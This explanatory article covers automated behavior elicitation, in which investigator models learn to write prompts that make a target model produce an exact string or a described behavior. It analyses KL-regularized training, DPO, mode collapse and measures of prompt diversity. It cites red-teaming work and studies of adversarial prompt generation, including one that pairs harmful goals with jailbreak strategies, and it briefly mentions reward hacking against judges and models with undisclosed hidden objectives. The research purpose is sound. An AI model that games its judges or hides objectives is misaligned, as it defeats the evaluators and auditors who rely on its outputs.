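# Prompt diversity and mode collapse when eliciting an exact string versus a described behavior

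## Two ways to state what a prompt search should find

Behavior elicitation is the search for prompts that make a language model respond in a chosen way. Developers use it to discover a model's behaviors before the public does. When they search for harmful behavior, they call it red teaming. For years people wrote most of the test prompts by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a second language model to write half a million test questions for a single chatbot. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models to write a prompt for whichever behavior the user specifies. The user can specify the behavior as an exact string of text or describe it in words.

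An exact-string target is a goal that requires the model under study, called the target model, to output a given string word for word. Researchers train another model, the investigator, to write prompts that make the target model do this. One of the strings in the experiments is a passage about the red panda, which includes the words "The red panda is not closely related to the giant panda". If the target were just that sentence, the output "Giant pandas are no close relatives of red pandas" would count as a failure, although it states the same fact.

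Now suppose that the target model should respond like someone who cannot bear to throw anything away. A monologue about a drawer of old receipts would do, and so would a letter to a landlord about the boxes in the hallway. This goal is a behavior description, or rubric. Nobody could list all the strings that fit it, so a further model, the judge, scores each response against the description. (Li and colleagues call the judge the verifier.)

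Prompts that work in the same way form a prompt family. For the red panda sentence, a request to repeat it belongs to one family, and the opening of a zoology article that would naturally continue into the sentence belongs to another. A search can return thousands of differently worded prompts that all belong to one family. Mode collapse occurs when a trained model concentrates its outputs on a few patterns even though others would also succeed. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) attributes this to training that only maximizes expected reward, which leads the model to produce a few high-scoring responses and drop others that are equally good.

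An auditor looking for a hidden objective, a goal that a model acquired in training and does not disclose, cannot know beforehand which kind of prompt will reveal it, so a thousand prompts of the same kind may be little better than one. This is already a practical concern, since the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found notable behaviors in real audits, and the alignment assessment of Claude 4 describes some of them.

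### The two rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the ones before it, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, with $y_t$ for the token at position $t$:

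$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t} p(y_t\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly, so researchers usually work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and the more negative the value, the less likely the string. If each token in a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 12%, or a log-probability of −2.1. At 0.99 per token, the sentence's probability rises to about 82%. A prompt that reliably produces an exact sentence therefore has to make nearly every token in it close to certain.

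Li and colleagues use this log-probability as the reward for an exact string:

$$\text{string reward}=\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim P,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_m(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $P$ is a collection of target strings, $p_\theta$ is the investigator with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $p_m$ is the target model, which stays fixed. For each string $y$ drawn from $P$, the investigator writes a prompt $x$, and the reward is the log-probability of $y$ after $x$ in the target model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such draws. The target model does not have to generate anything to compute this reward. Raising the chance of the red panda sentence from one in a million to one in a thousand already improves the reward, so training can make progress before a prompt succeeds.

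For a behavior description the procedure has more steps. The description consists of a question $R$ about the response and the answer $a$ that the investigator should bring about. An example from Li and colleagues is the question "Why do veins appear blue?" with the answer "due to deoxygenated blood", a common misconception. For the hoarding case, $R$ might ask whether the speaker has lasting trouble parting with possessions, and $a$ would be "Yes". The investigator writes a prompt $x$ from $R$ and $a$. The target model then generates one response $y$ by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at each step. Finally the judge, $p_v$, assigns a probability to the wanted answer:

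$$\text{description reward}=\mathbb{E}_{\,(R,a)\sim P,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid R,a)}\big[\log p_v(a\mid R,y)\big]$$

(The paper's equation prints $p_m$, but its text and later equations use $p_v$ for the judge.) The experimenter fixes the response $y$ in advance under the string reward, whereas the target model produces it under the description reward. Under the description reward, responses earn the same reward if the judge assigns them the same probability, so the receipts and the letter to the landlord could both earn the maximum.

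*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rubric, which returns 1 if the response meets the criteria and 0 otherwise. Either a language model or a short program can do the checking. Since a program can check for one exact string, an exact-string target is in a sense the narrowest possible rubric, and descriptions range from nearly that narrow to very loose. A yes-or-no check doesn't measure how close a prompt comes to working, so a prompt that almost works gets the same 0 as one that fails completely.

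Judges can also give partial credit. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), the judge reads one prompt and one response and assigns one of four labels, worth 1.0 for a strong match, 0.5 for a partial match, 0.2 for a weak or ambiguous one and 0 for none. The judge's instructions define the behavior, give worked examples for each label, and tell it to score the stance of the response rather than surface words. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a rubric acts as a prompt to the judge, so its wording and format can shift the score. The search therefore optimizes for whatever the judge accepts, which can be wider or narrower than the plain meaning of the description. Li and colleagues report some cases of reward hacking against their judges, where high scores came from exploiting the scoring rather than from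 the behavior.

### One investigator for many targets

For a single string, the task is to find the prompt $x$ with the highest $p_m(y\mid x)$. Trying every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens, and most useful prompts are longer. Other methods improve one prompt step by step, but they start over for each new string, and each step requires queries to the target model.

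Li and colleagues instead do most of the computation once, during training, which is called amortization. The investigator trains on many targets and learns a general mapping from target to prompt. In the experiment that includes the red panda passage, they trained it on a million pairs of prompt and response, refined it on 25,000 target strings, and evaluated it on 4,096. For each target they drew 25 candidate prompts and kept the one with the highest log-probability. Their tests with descriptions covered 3,600 rubrics about factual errors and 3,804 about personality traits, and a separate search for each would have taken a great deal of computation. Huang and colleagues, who measure the work a search requires by the number of distinct queries to the target model, likewise note that a prompt distribution learned once may serve many test objectives.

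A search for one target can end with one prompt, whereas an amortized search produces an investigator that defines a probability distribution over prompts. In most cases several inputs satisfy the criteria, so Huang and colleagues aim for a distribution from which a sample will probably succeed. It then makes sense to ask how spread out that distribution is. Sharing one investigator among thousands of strings may also have a drawback. A method that works for any string, such as asking for a copy, raises the average reward across all of them, while a prompt that leads naturally into a sentence about red pandas helps only with that sentence.

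Neither reward contains anything about variety. Li and colleagues therefore add two terms to the string reward and carry them over to descriptions:

$$\text{reward}+\beta_1\,H(p_\theta)-\beta_2\,H(p_\theta,p_m)$$

The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ measures how spread out the investigator's distribution over prompts is. It is zero if the investigator always writes the same prompt for a given target. The term $H(p_\theta,p_m)$ is large when the prompts are improbable under the target model, so subtracting it favors fluent language over gibberish. The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each term counts.

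### How the investigator learns

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. The examples take little compute to make, because running the target model forwards is much easier than working backwards from a response. Li and colleagues had the target model continue the openings of web pages, then trained the investigator to predict each opening from its continuation. (The target is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that continues text and hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so a "prompt" is just the text that comes first.) After this stage, the investigator writes prompts on the right subject. Given a response about teaching strategies, for example, it tends to write something about education. But this stage doesn't check whether the prompts it writes produce the response.

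Reinforcement learning supplies that check. The model being trained, which the field calls the policy, produces an output, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts so that high-reward outputs become more likely. Lambert describes the contrast with supervised fine-tuning in terms of what each update uses: fine-tuning pushes the model token by token towards a given text, while training on preferences compares whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid. Most methods of this type also keep the policy $\pi$ near a saved reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by maximizing

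$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. A large $\beta$ ties the policy closely to the reference, and a small one lets it move away in pursuit of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credit the KL term with preserving variety and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

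Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, pursues the same objective without a separate reinforcement-learning loop. It needs only pairs of outputs in which one is better. Rafailov and colleagues designed it for human preferences; in the string case Li and colleagues let the target model's probabilities decide. For a string $y$, the investigator writes several prompts (five in the web-text experiment). From a pair of them, the prompt that gives $y$ the higher probability becomes the winner $x^w$ and the other the loser $x^l$. Let $s(x)$ measure how far training has shifted the investigator towards a prompt $x$, compared with the reference model:

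$$s(x)=\log p_\theta(x\mid y)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)$$

Training then maximizes

$$\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(x^w)-s(x^l)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before the first update the investigator and the reference model are identical, so both shifts are zero and $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta=1$ the value rises to 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$ the same value requires the ratio between winner and loser to grow about a millionfold, which is why a small $\beta$ permits such large departures from the reference. Each update raises the winner and lowers the loser, with most force on pairs that the investigator still ranks the wrong way round.

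DPO in this form uses only which prompt won, not the margin. A narrow win counts as much as a large one, so a family of prompts with a small but consistent advantage can win pair after pair.

When the target is a described behavior, Li and colleagues first train a model to write responses that the judge scores highly, using the judge's probability to select the better responses. They then train an investigator to write prompts that produce those responses.

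### The claim, and the two questions inside it

The two definitions suggest, with good reason, that investigators trained on strings should write a narrower set of prompts than investigators trained on descriptions. If the sentence is fixed word for word, a prompt succeeds only by making that one sequence of tokens very likely. An ordinary question about red pandas will rarely do this, since the target model can answer in many other words, so the prompts that work will usually contain the sentence or lead closely into it. With a description, a prompt can succeed by eliciting any response that fits. Suppose the description is "states that red pandas and giant pandas are not close relatives", and count a prompt as successful when the target model's greedy response passes. Provided the judge accepts the original sentence, every prompt that works for the sentence also works for the description,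 and so do many others.

The last step does not follow from the others, because the claim confuses how many prompts an objective admits with how many of those a trained investigator writes. The admissible prompts are all the prompts that meet an objective at a stated level of success, whether or not any search finds them. They depend on the target model and the objective (including the judge, if there is one). What the investigator writes also depends on its starting point, the training method and settings such as $\beta$.

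Even in what they admit, the two objectives differ less cleanly than the panda example suggests. The argument compares a description with a string that satisfies it, so it doesn't rank a string and a description chosen separately. An enormous range of questions will produce the exact string "Yes.", for example. Longer strings can also be elicited in more than one way. Li and colleagues point out that "over the lazy dog" follows both from a request to repeat it and from the words "The quick brown fox jumps". A description also allows copying, since a prompt can ask the target model to repeat any text that fits.

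Perez and colleagues had an early example of a trained model narrowing to one kind of prompt without an exact string as its target. Their reward came from a classifier that scored whether a chatbot's reply was offensive, a property that very many replies could have. They included a KL penalty to keep the prompt-writing model from collapsing onto a single output. With the weakest penalty they tried, the model's questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible", in variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Less heavily optimized versions of the same model had drawn offensive replies with other kinds of question. So if an investigator trained on exact strings keeps writing one kind of prompt, that is weak evidence that no other kind would elicit those strings.

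## Why an objective can admit many prompts while training keeps few

Suppose a set $S$ of acceptable responses includes a particular string $y$. For the red panda, $y$ could be the encyclopedia sentence, and $S$ could contain every response that states the same fact. The target model gives one response at a time, so the probability that its response falls in $S$ is the sum of the probabilities of the members of $S$:

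$$P(S\mid x)=\sum_{y'\in S}p_m(y'\mid x)\;\ge\;p_m(y\mid x)$$

The inequality holds because $p_m(y\mid x)$ is one of the terms in the sum and none of the others can be negative. A prompt that produces $y$ at least half the time therefore produces something in $S$ at least half the time. The same is true at any other success level, so every prompt that is admissible for the string is also admissible for the description.

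The description reward that Li and colleagues use, however, depends only on the greedy response. If the judge fully accepts $y$, a prompt that produces $y$ more than half the time still passes, because each token of $y$ must then have a probability above one half, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding produces $y$. A prompt that produces $y$ only 30% of the time may fail, since the greedy response could be something else that the judge rejects.

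So the description admits at least as many prompts as the string. How an investigator divides its output among these prompts depends on the target distribution used in training.

### The best distribution for a given reward

Take a single target and write $q(x)$ for the probability that the investigator writes prompt $x$, and $r(x)$ for the reward of that prompt. With the entropy and fluency terms included, the objective is

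$$J(q)=\sum_x q(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta_1\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)\;+\;\beta_2\sum_x q(x)\log p_m(x)$$

To find the $q$ that maximizes it, give each prompt the weight

$$w(x)=p_m(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta_1\big)$$

and let $Z$ be the sum of all the weights. (The sum is finite because Li and colleagues limit prompts to 128 tokens.) Dividing each weight by $Z$ gives a probability distribution, $q^*(x)=w(x)/Z$. Since $\beta_1\log w(x)$ equals $r(x)+\beta_2\log p_m(x)$, the objective becomes

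$$J(q)=\beta_1\sum_x q(x)\big[\log w(x)-\log q(x)\big]=\beta_1\log Z-\beta_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $q$. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so there is exactly one best distribution:

$$q^*(x)\;\propto\;p_m(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta_1\big)$$

The factor $p_m(x)$, the probability that the target model would write the prompt without being asked for anything, acts as a prior. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ sets how much the prior counts, and a small $\beta_1$ magnifies differences in reward. When $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are equal, the extra terms amount to a KL penalty for moving away from $p_m$.

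*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning in general, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ and an additional entropy bonus of weight $\eta$. In the notation here, $\beta_1=\beta+\eta$ and $\beta_2=\beta$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) also separates the two weights, so developers can raise diversity without changing the pull towards the reference model. In its experiments, the best results came from an entropy weight between 1 and the ordinary setting, where both weights are equal.

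For an exact string, the reward is $\log p_m(y\mid x)$. Setting both weights to 1 gives

$$q^*(x)\;\propto\;p_m(x)\,p_m(y\mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule this is $p_m(x\mid y)$, the posterior probability of the prompt given the string. If the target model generated a very large number of texts, each a prompt followed by a response, the prompts in the texts whose response was $y$ would be distributed as $q^*$. Li and colleagues present their method as an approximation to this posterior. Smaller weights make the distribution sharper than the posterior. At $\beta_1=\beta_2=0.1$ the formula raises $p_m(y\mid x)$ to the tenth power, as if ten independent responses to the same prompt had all been $y$.

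### Four families of prompt

An invented example shows how the formula affects prompt families. Besides copying and continuation, it includes topic headings, which only announce the subject, and role descriptions, which give the target model a character to play. A family's prior share is how often it would appear in the target model's own writing.

| Family | Prior share | Success, exact string | Success, described behavior |
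|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Continuation | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Topic heading | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Role description | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.70 |

Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the success rate, all prompts in a family succeed equally often, and $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$. Each family's share is then proportional to its prior share times its success rate raised to the power $1/\beta$. For the exact string at $\beta=1$, this product is $0.05\times0.90=0.045$ for copying, 0.009 for continuation, 0.003 for topic heading and 0.0002 for role description. Copying therefore makes up 79% of the 0.0572 total, although it had the smallest prior share.

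The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of families. It is 4 when all four are equally common, 1 when only one remains, and 3.3 for the prior shares.

| Objective and $\beta$ | Copying | Continuation | Topic heading | Role description | Effective number | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, 1 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 0.3% | 1.9 | 71% |
| Description, 1 | 7% | 45% | 25% | 23% | 3.4 | 62% |
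| String, 0.1 | >99.9% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Description, 0.1 | 67% | 10% | 1% | 22% | 2.4 | 82% |
| String, 0.02 | >99.9% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1.0 | 90% |
| Description, 0.02 | >99.9% | ~0 | ~0 | ~0 | 1.0 | 90% |

Training on the description keeps more prompt families because their rewards are closer together. Copying succeeds 45 times as often as continuation when the target is the string, but only 1.5 times as often when it is the description. At $\beta=0.1$, those ratios become $45^{10}\approx3\times10^{16}$ and $1.5^{10}\approx58$. The prior favors continuation nine to one, which is far too little to offset the first ratio but reduces the second to about 6.

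Lowering $\beta$ further removes the advantage. In this example the string's distribution reaches 99% copying at $\beta\approx0.55$, and the description's does so at about 0.04. All four families satisfy the description at least half the time, so all four are admissible at a threshold of one half, but at $\beta=0.02$ the best distribution consists almost entirely of the family with the highest success rate. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general version for strategies, showing that the optimum puts a probability arbitrarily close to 1 on the best strategy when the gap in reward between it and the runner-up is large enough relative to $\beta$. The theorem also covers Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, so changing the penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the collapse.

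A description can even produce a narrower distribution of prompts than an exact string does. Suppose two equally common families of prompts each elicit a certain string 10% of the time. The first satisfies a broader description 90% of the time, and the second satisfies it only when it produces the string, so 10% of the time. Every prompt succeeds at least as often on the description as on the string, as the inclusion requires. The string's distribution is split evenly between the families at every $\beta$, while the description's favors the first by nine to one at $\beta=1$ and by more than three billion to one at $\beta=0.1$. The comparison between strings and descriptions therefore depends on how unequal the success rates are, which has to be measured.

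### What the weights do and do not control

Li and colleagues set $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.1$ in their experiment on web text. These values make the exponent on the prior one sixth, so rare prompts become much more likely relative to common ones. If each family in the example were a single prompt, the effective number would rise to 3.9 for the description but stay at 1.0 for the string, with copying at 99.7%.

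Real families contain many wordings, and the number of wordings affects a family's share for reasons that have little to do with how its prompts work. Suppose two families have the same reward and the same prior share, but the first contains one prompt and the second contains a million equally likely ones. With an exponent of one sixth, the second ends up about 100,000 times as common as the first, because the entropy term operates on individual prompts and so raises the share of families with many wordings. An investigator can therefore have high entropy because it phrases the same request in many ways.

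The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. The example used a logarithmic reward, as Li and colleagues do. With the plain success rate as the reward, $\beta=1$ would leave an effective 3.6 families even for the exact string, but the prompts would succeed only 11% of the time on average, because the difference between 0.90 and 0.02 has little effect on that scale. So the same $\beta$ can apply different pressure in an experiment that uses log-probabilities than in one that uses scores between 0 and 1.

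For descriptions, Li and colleagues use two-stage training in which the prompt-writing model works from another model's response, so its target is always an exact string. This extra step would not change the result if all weights were 1, both models reached their optimum, and the target model sampled its responses, because averaging $p_m(x\mid y)$ over suitable responses, each weighted by its posterior probability, gives the posterior for the description. With smaller weights, the step does change the result, because the prompt-writing model is trained on the steep differences in reward that come with an exact string. It may end up copying whichever response the other model supplied, in which case the prompts would vary in content with the responses but all belong to one family.

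### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen and colleagues compare two outputs under the best distribution. $Z$ cancels out of the ratio, which leaves a short formula (written here for prompts, with $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model):

$$\log\frac{q^*(x_1)}{q^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

A difference in reward thus has an exponential effect. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta=0.001$, a commonly used value, the better one becomes about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. The formula also gives the value of $\beta$ at which one output overtakes another as the more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common type of output that earned 0.75 and a rarer type that earned 1.0. They predicted a switch at about $\beta=0.13$, and the simulated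 distribution switched between 0.15 and 0.10. They conclude that collapse under weak regularization is the result of successful optimization, and that neither more computation nor better exploration would prevent it.

The word "designed" in their title goes further than this. In the same simulations, both types of output remain common at some settings of $\beta$, and in the four-family example the description keeps most of the variety at $\beta=1$. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), limits the claim to "common settings" such as weak regularization and equal rewards for every correct answer.

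*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Since the exponential is never zero, every output that the reference model could produce keeps some probability, and the paper counts this as avoiding mode collapse. This avoids collapse only in a very weak sense. Under the description at $\beta=0.02$, role descriptions make up about one prompt in 70,000, so a sample of 25 candidates would almost never include one.

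Others blame the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own outputs and has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution. Forward KL averages over the other distribution and is reputed to cover every peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to reverse KL and approximates forward KL by training a model to match a reward-weighted distribution over each group of sampled answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that these reputations come from fitting a distribution too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match the desired distribution under either divergence, so if that distribution is 99.9% copying, a perfectly matched model copies 99.9% of the time. They also show that merely replacing the penalty on distance from the reference model with its forward version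 leads to a different optimum, which can be just as concentrated.

Their own remedy changes the reward. They choose a threshold for what counts as a good output, and among the outputs above it they pick one that the reference model finds likely, $z$, as an anchor. Every other good output $x$ then receives the reward

$$\bar r(x)=r(z)+\beta\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(z)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

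Substituting this into the formula for $q^*$ with $\beta_1=\beta_2=\beta$ cancels the prior and the differences in reward, so all good outputs become equally likely. In the four-family example with a threshold of 50% success, prompts from all four families would qualify for the described behavior, but only copying prompts would qualify for the exact string. Making the copying prompts equally likely would not add another family.

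Even when many outputs qualify, giving each one equal probability doesn't give each kind equal probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tried their method on a model that proposes drug molecules. In one task, with a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations, it found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, against 6,569 for the standard method, but the count of structurally different groups was no higher, at 59 against 67. The method did better on open-ended questions to a chat model, where ten samples contained between 4.1 and 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, against 3.9 with a comparable standard method.

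### Ties between equally good prompts

Ties arise easily when the judge's scores are only yes or no, or when many prompts reach the top score. If two prompts earn the same reward, the second term of the ratio formula is zero at every $\beta$, so the ratio between them stays the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues emphasize that lowering $\beta$ cannot make the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the more common one. If all four families in the example succeeded equally often, their shares would remain at 5%, 45%, 30% and 20% however weak the regularization.

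If many prompts completely satisfy a loose description, the optimum would keep most of the prior's variety. But a kind of prompt that the target model would hardly ever write by itself stays just as rare relative to the other successful ones, even if it works perfectly. Only a separate entropy bonus, with $\beta_1$ larger than $\beta_2$, moves tied prompts closer together in probability. If $\beta_2$ is zero, the prior drops out, and with a logarithmic reward and $\beta_1=1$, each prompt's probability is proportional to its success rate. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) aim for this kind of distribution in *Stable-GFlowNet*.

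### Collapse beyond the optimum

The calculations so far assume that training reaches the optimal distribution. Actual training uses a limited number of samples and steps, and it can lose variety that the optimum would keep.

GX-Chen and colleagues asked a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both answers equally as long as the format was right. At the optimum, the two answers would keep the ratio they had before training. In every run but one, standard training produced a model that gave only one answer, usually 1, which the original model favored. The original model's skew may explain part of this, but it cannot explain why the other answer disappeared, because a model that kept the original ratio would still give both.

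Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They cite GX-Chen and colleagues but locate the cause in the way a model learns from its own samples. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with current probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 60% and 20%, and the remaining 20% of outputs are wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.8 and both correct answers are 0.2 above it. The right-hand side is $0.6\times0.2-0.2\times0.2=0.08$, so the more common answer pulls further ahead although the two are equally good. In a test on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, a standard method with an entropy bonus still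 put most of its probability on one of them.

Sinha and colleagues claim that this happens regardless of KL or entropy regularization, but that is too strong, because their equation contains no regularization term. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, and the regularized objective has the single optimum derived above, where tied answers keep their original ratio. Later in the paper, they describe the KL penalty as opposing the pressure to collapse. The drift also weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the correct ones are then barely above average. Their argument best describes training before it reaches the optimum, when regularization is weak, and in that case it fits the experiment with 1 and 2. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites a related analysis by Gai and colleagues, in which training with a KL penalty amplifies the original model's imbalance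 among correct answers.

Sampling also weakens the penalty that should preserve variety. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generators, points out that the KL term acts only on outputs the model produces. Once a kind of output stops appearing in the samples, nothing in training brings it back. The round of DPO in Li and colleagues' web-text experiment drew on 125,000 prompts, and a family whose share had fallen to one in ten million would probably not appear among them.

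DPO brings difficulties of its own. Li and colleagues' algorithm takes the current investigator as the reference model at the start of each round. If every round reached its optimum, the rewards would accumulate in the exponent, so five rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would end at the same distribution as a single round at 0.02. (They used one round of DPO in the web-text experiment and as many as 15 in others.)

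The optimum formula also fits DPO only loosely. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for preferences in which the worse output sometimes wins, and does so more often when the two rewards are closer. In Li and colleagues' pairs the better prompt always wins, so the quantity that DPO maximizes keeps rising as the gap between winner and loser widens, and no finite gap maximizes it. The length of training or the limits of what the network can learn then determine how far the investigator widens the gap, and $\beta$ only influences the pace.

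The description's advantage in the four-family example came entirely from smaller margins, which DPO in this form ignores. Copying has the highest success rate in both columns of the table, so it would win every pair against another family whether the target is a string or a description, and training would push towards it in the same way. In practice, though, success rates vary from prompt to prompt within a family. Where a description brings the families' averages close together, a good role description will often beat a mediocre request to copy, which gives the investigator a reason to keep writing both.

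## How the diversity of prompts is measured

To find out whether an investigator has kept one prompt family or several, researchers take a sample of its prompts and reduce it to a number. Several such numbers are in use, and they can disagree even about very small sets. Here are two sets of prompts for the hoarding behavior:

| Set | Prompt | Family |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pretend to be someone who keeps every receipt | Role description |
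| A | Answer as a retired sailor with forty broken umbrellas | Role description |
| B | Repeat: I could never throw away my old receipts | Copying |
| B | I could never throw away my old receipts because | Continuation |

The two prompts in set A share no words, but both ask the target model to play a character. The two prompts in set B share eight words in a row, but the first asks for a copy and the second gives the target model the start of a text to continue. A measure of wording therefore ranks A as more varied than B, while a count of families reverses the order.

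### Entropy

Li and colleagues report the entropy of the investigator's distribution alongside its success. For a target $y$ it is

$$H=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid y)}\big[-\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\big]$$

and the reported figure averages this over many targets. To estimate it, researchers sample prompts from the investigator and average the negative log-probability that it assigns to each. This is cheap and needs no second model, but it does need the investigator's probabilities, so it can't be applied to prompts that people wrote or to a model that hides its probabilities.

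Because entropy rises with the number of wordings as well as the number of families, it helps to separate the two. If each prompt $x$ belongs to exactly one family $F$, then

$$H(x)=H(F)+H(x\mid F)$$

The first part is the spread over families, and the second is the average spread of wordings within a family. Suppose one investigator always asks for a copy and chooses evenly among 1,000 phrasings. The entropy of its prompts is $\ln 1000\approx6.9$, all of it from wording. If another investigator chooses evenly among four families with two phrasings each, the entropy of its prompts is $\ln 8\approx2.1$, less than a third as much, even though it uses more families.

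Longer prompts tend to have higher entropy, because the log-probability of a prompt is a sum over its tokens. Dividing by length removes most of this effect but gives entropy per token instead of per prompt, and the two cannot be compared.

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a model's entropy did not collapse but its prompts had low diversity. The full method trains a model to write adversarial prompts, in alternation with a defending model and an evaluating model. One variant trained only the prompt writer, with a penalty for repetitive prompts. Its prompts scored 0.156 for diversity, against 0.588 for the full method. The entropy record for this variant covers steps 201 to 400, and the diversity score comes from the fourth round of training, which is probably later, so timing may explain part of the mismatch between entropy and diversity.

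### Shared wording

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ consecutive words. If $G_i$ is the set of n-grams in prompt $i$, the Jaccard distance between two prompts is

$$1-\frac{|G_i\cap G_j|}{|G_i\cup G_j|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two sets of n-grams are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. For 3-grams, the distance between the prompts in set A is 1. The prompts in set B have seven 3-grams each and share six, so their distance is $1-6/8=0.25$.

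Self-BLEU is a related measure. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a text by how many of its n-grams also occur in reference texts. Self-BLEU takes each of the $N$ prompts in turn and uses the others as its references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i\,\exp\Big(\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}\log p_n(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $p_n(x_i)$ is the share of the prompt's n-grams that occur in the other prompts, $b_i$ is a penalty for prompts shorter than their references, and $K$ is usually 4. A high value means repetition. Each added prompt gives the others more chances of a match, so the value tends to rise with the size of the set, and comparisons need sets of equal size. Tan and colleagues average a version of this measure with cosine similarity, explained below, and subtract the result from 1. (The printed formula subtracts terms that the paper has already defined as negative,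 which would put the scores above 1. The reported scores make sense only with plain similarities.)

Neither measure detects paraphrases. Requests to copy an exact string also overlap because each must contain the string. The red panda sentence has eleven words, and therefore nine 3-grams, so two requests to copy it that differ only in their three-word introductions are 0.4 apart. With a 100-word passage and introductions of the same length, the distance drops to about 0.06. Prompts for an exact string can therefore look more repetitive than prompts for a described behavior just because the string is long.

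### Distance between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, $e(x)$, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two such lists is 1 when they point the same way. The usual measure of diversity averages the cosine distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ prompts:

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[1-\cos(e(x_i),e(x_j))\big]$$

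Some papers halve each term so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The measure can detect that two differently worded prompts mean the same thing, which n-gram overlap cannot.

However, an average over pairs is a poor measure of the number of families. If there are $m$ equally common families, with identical prompts within each family and the same distance $d$ between any two families, then $D$ in a large sample is $d(1-1/m)$. This is $0.5d$ for two families, $0.9d$ for ten and $0.99d$ for a hundred, so going from ten families to a hundred raises $D$ by only 10%.

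A more serious problem is that embeddings mostly reflect what a prompt is about. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined each of 50 goals from a benchmark of harmful requests with strategies from two published lists, and used a language model to write a prompt for each combination. In one comparison, prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered this to 0.649, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.347. Across both lists and two embedding models, changing the goal had 2.3 to 5.4 times the effect of changing the strategy.

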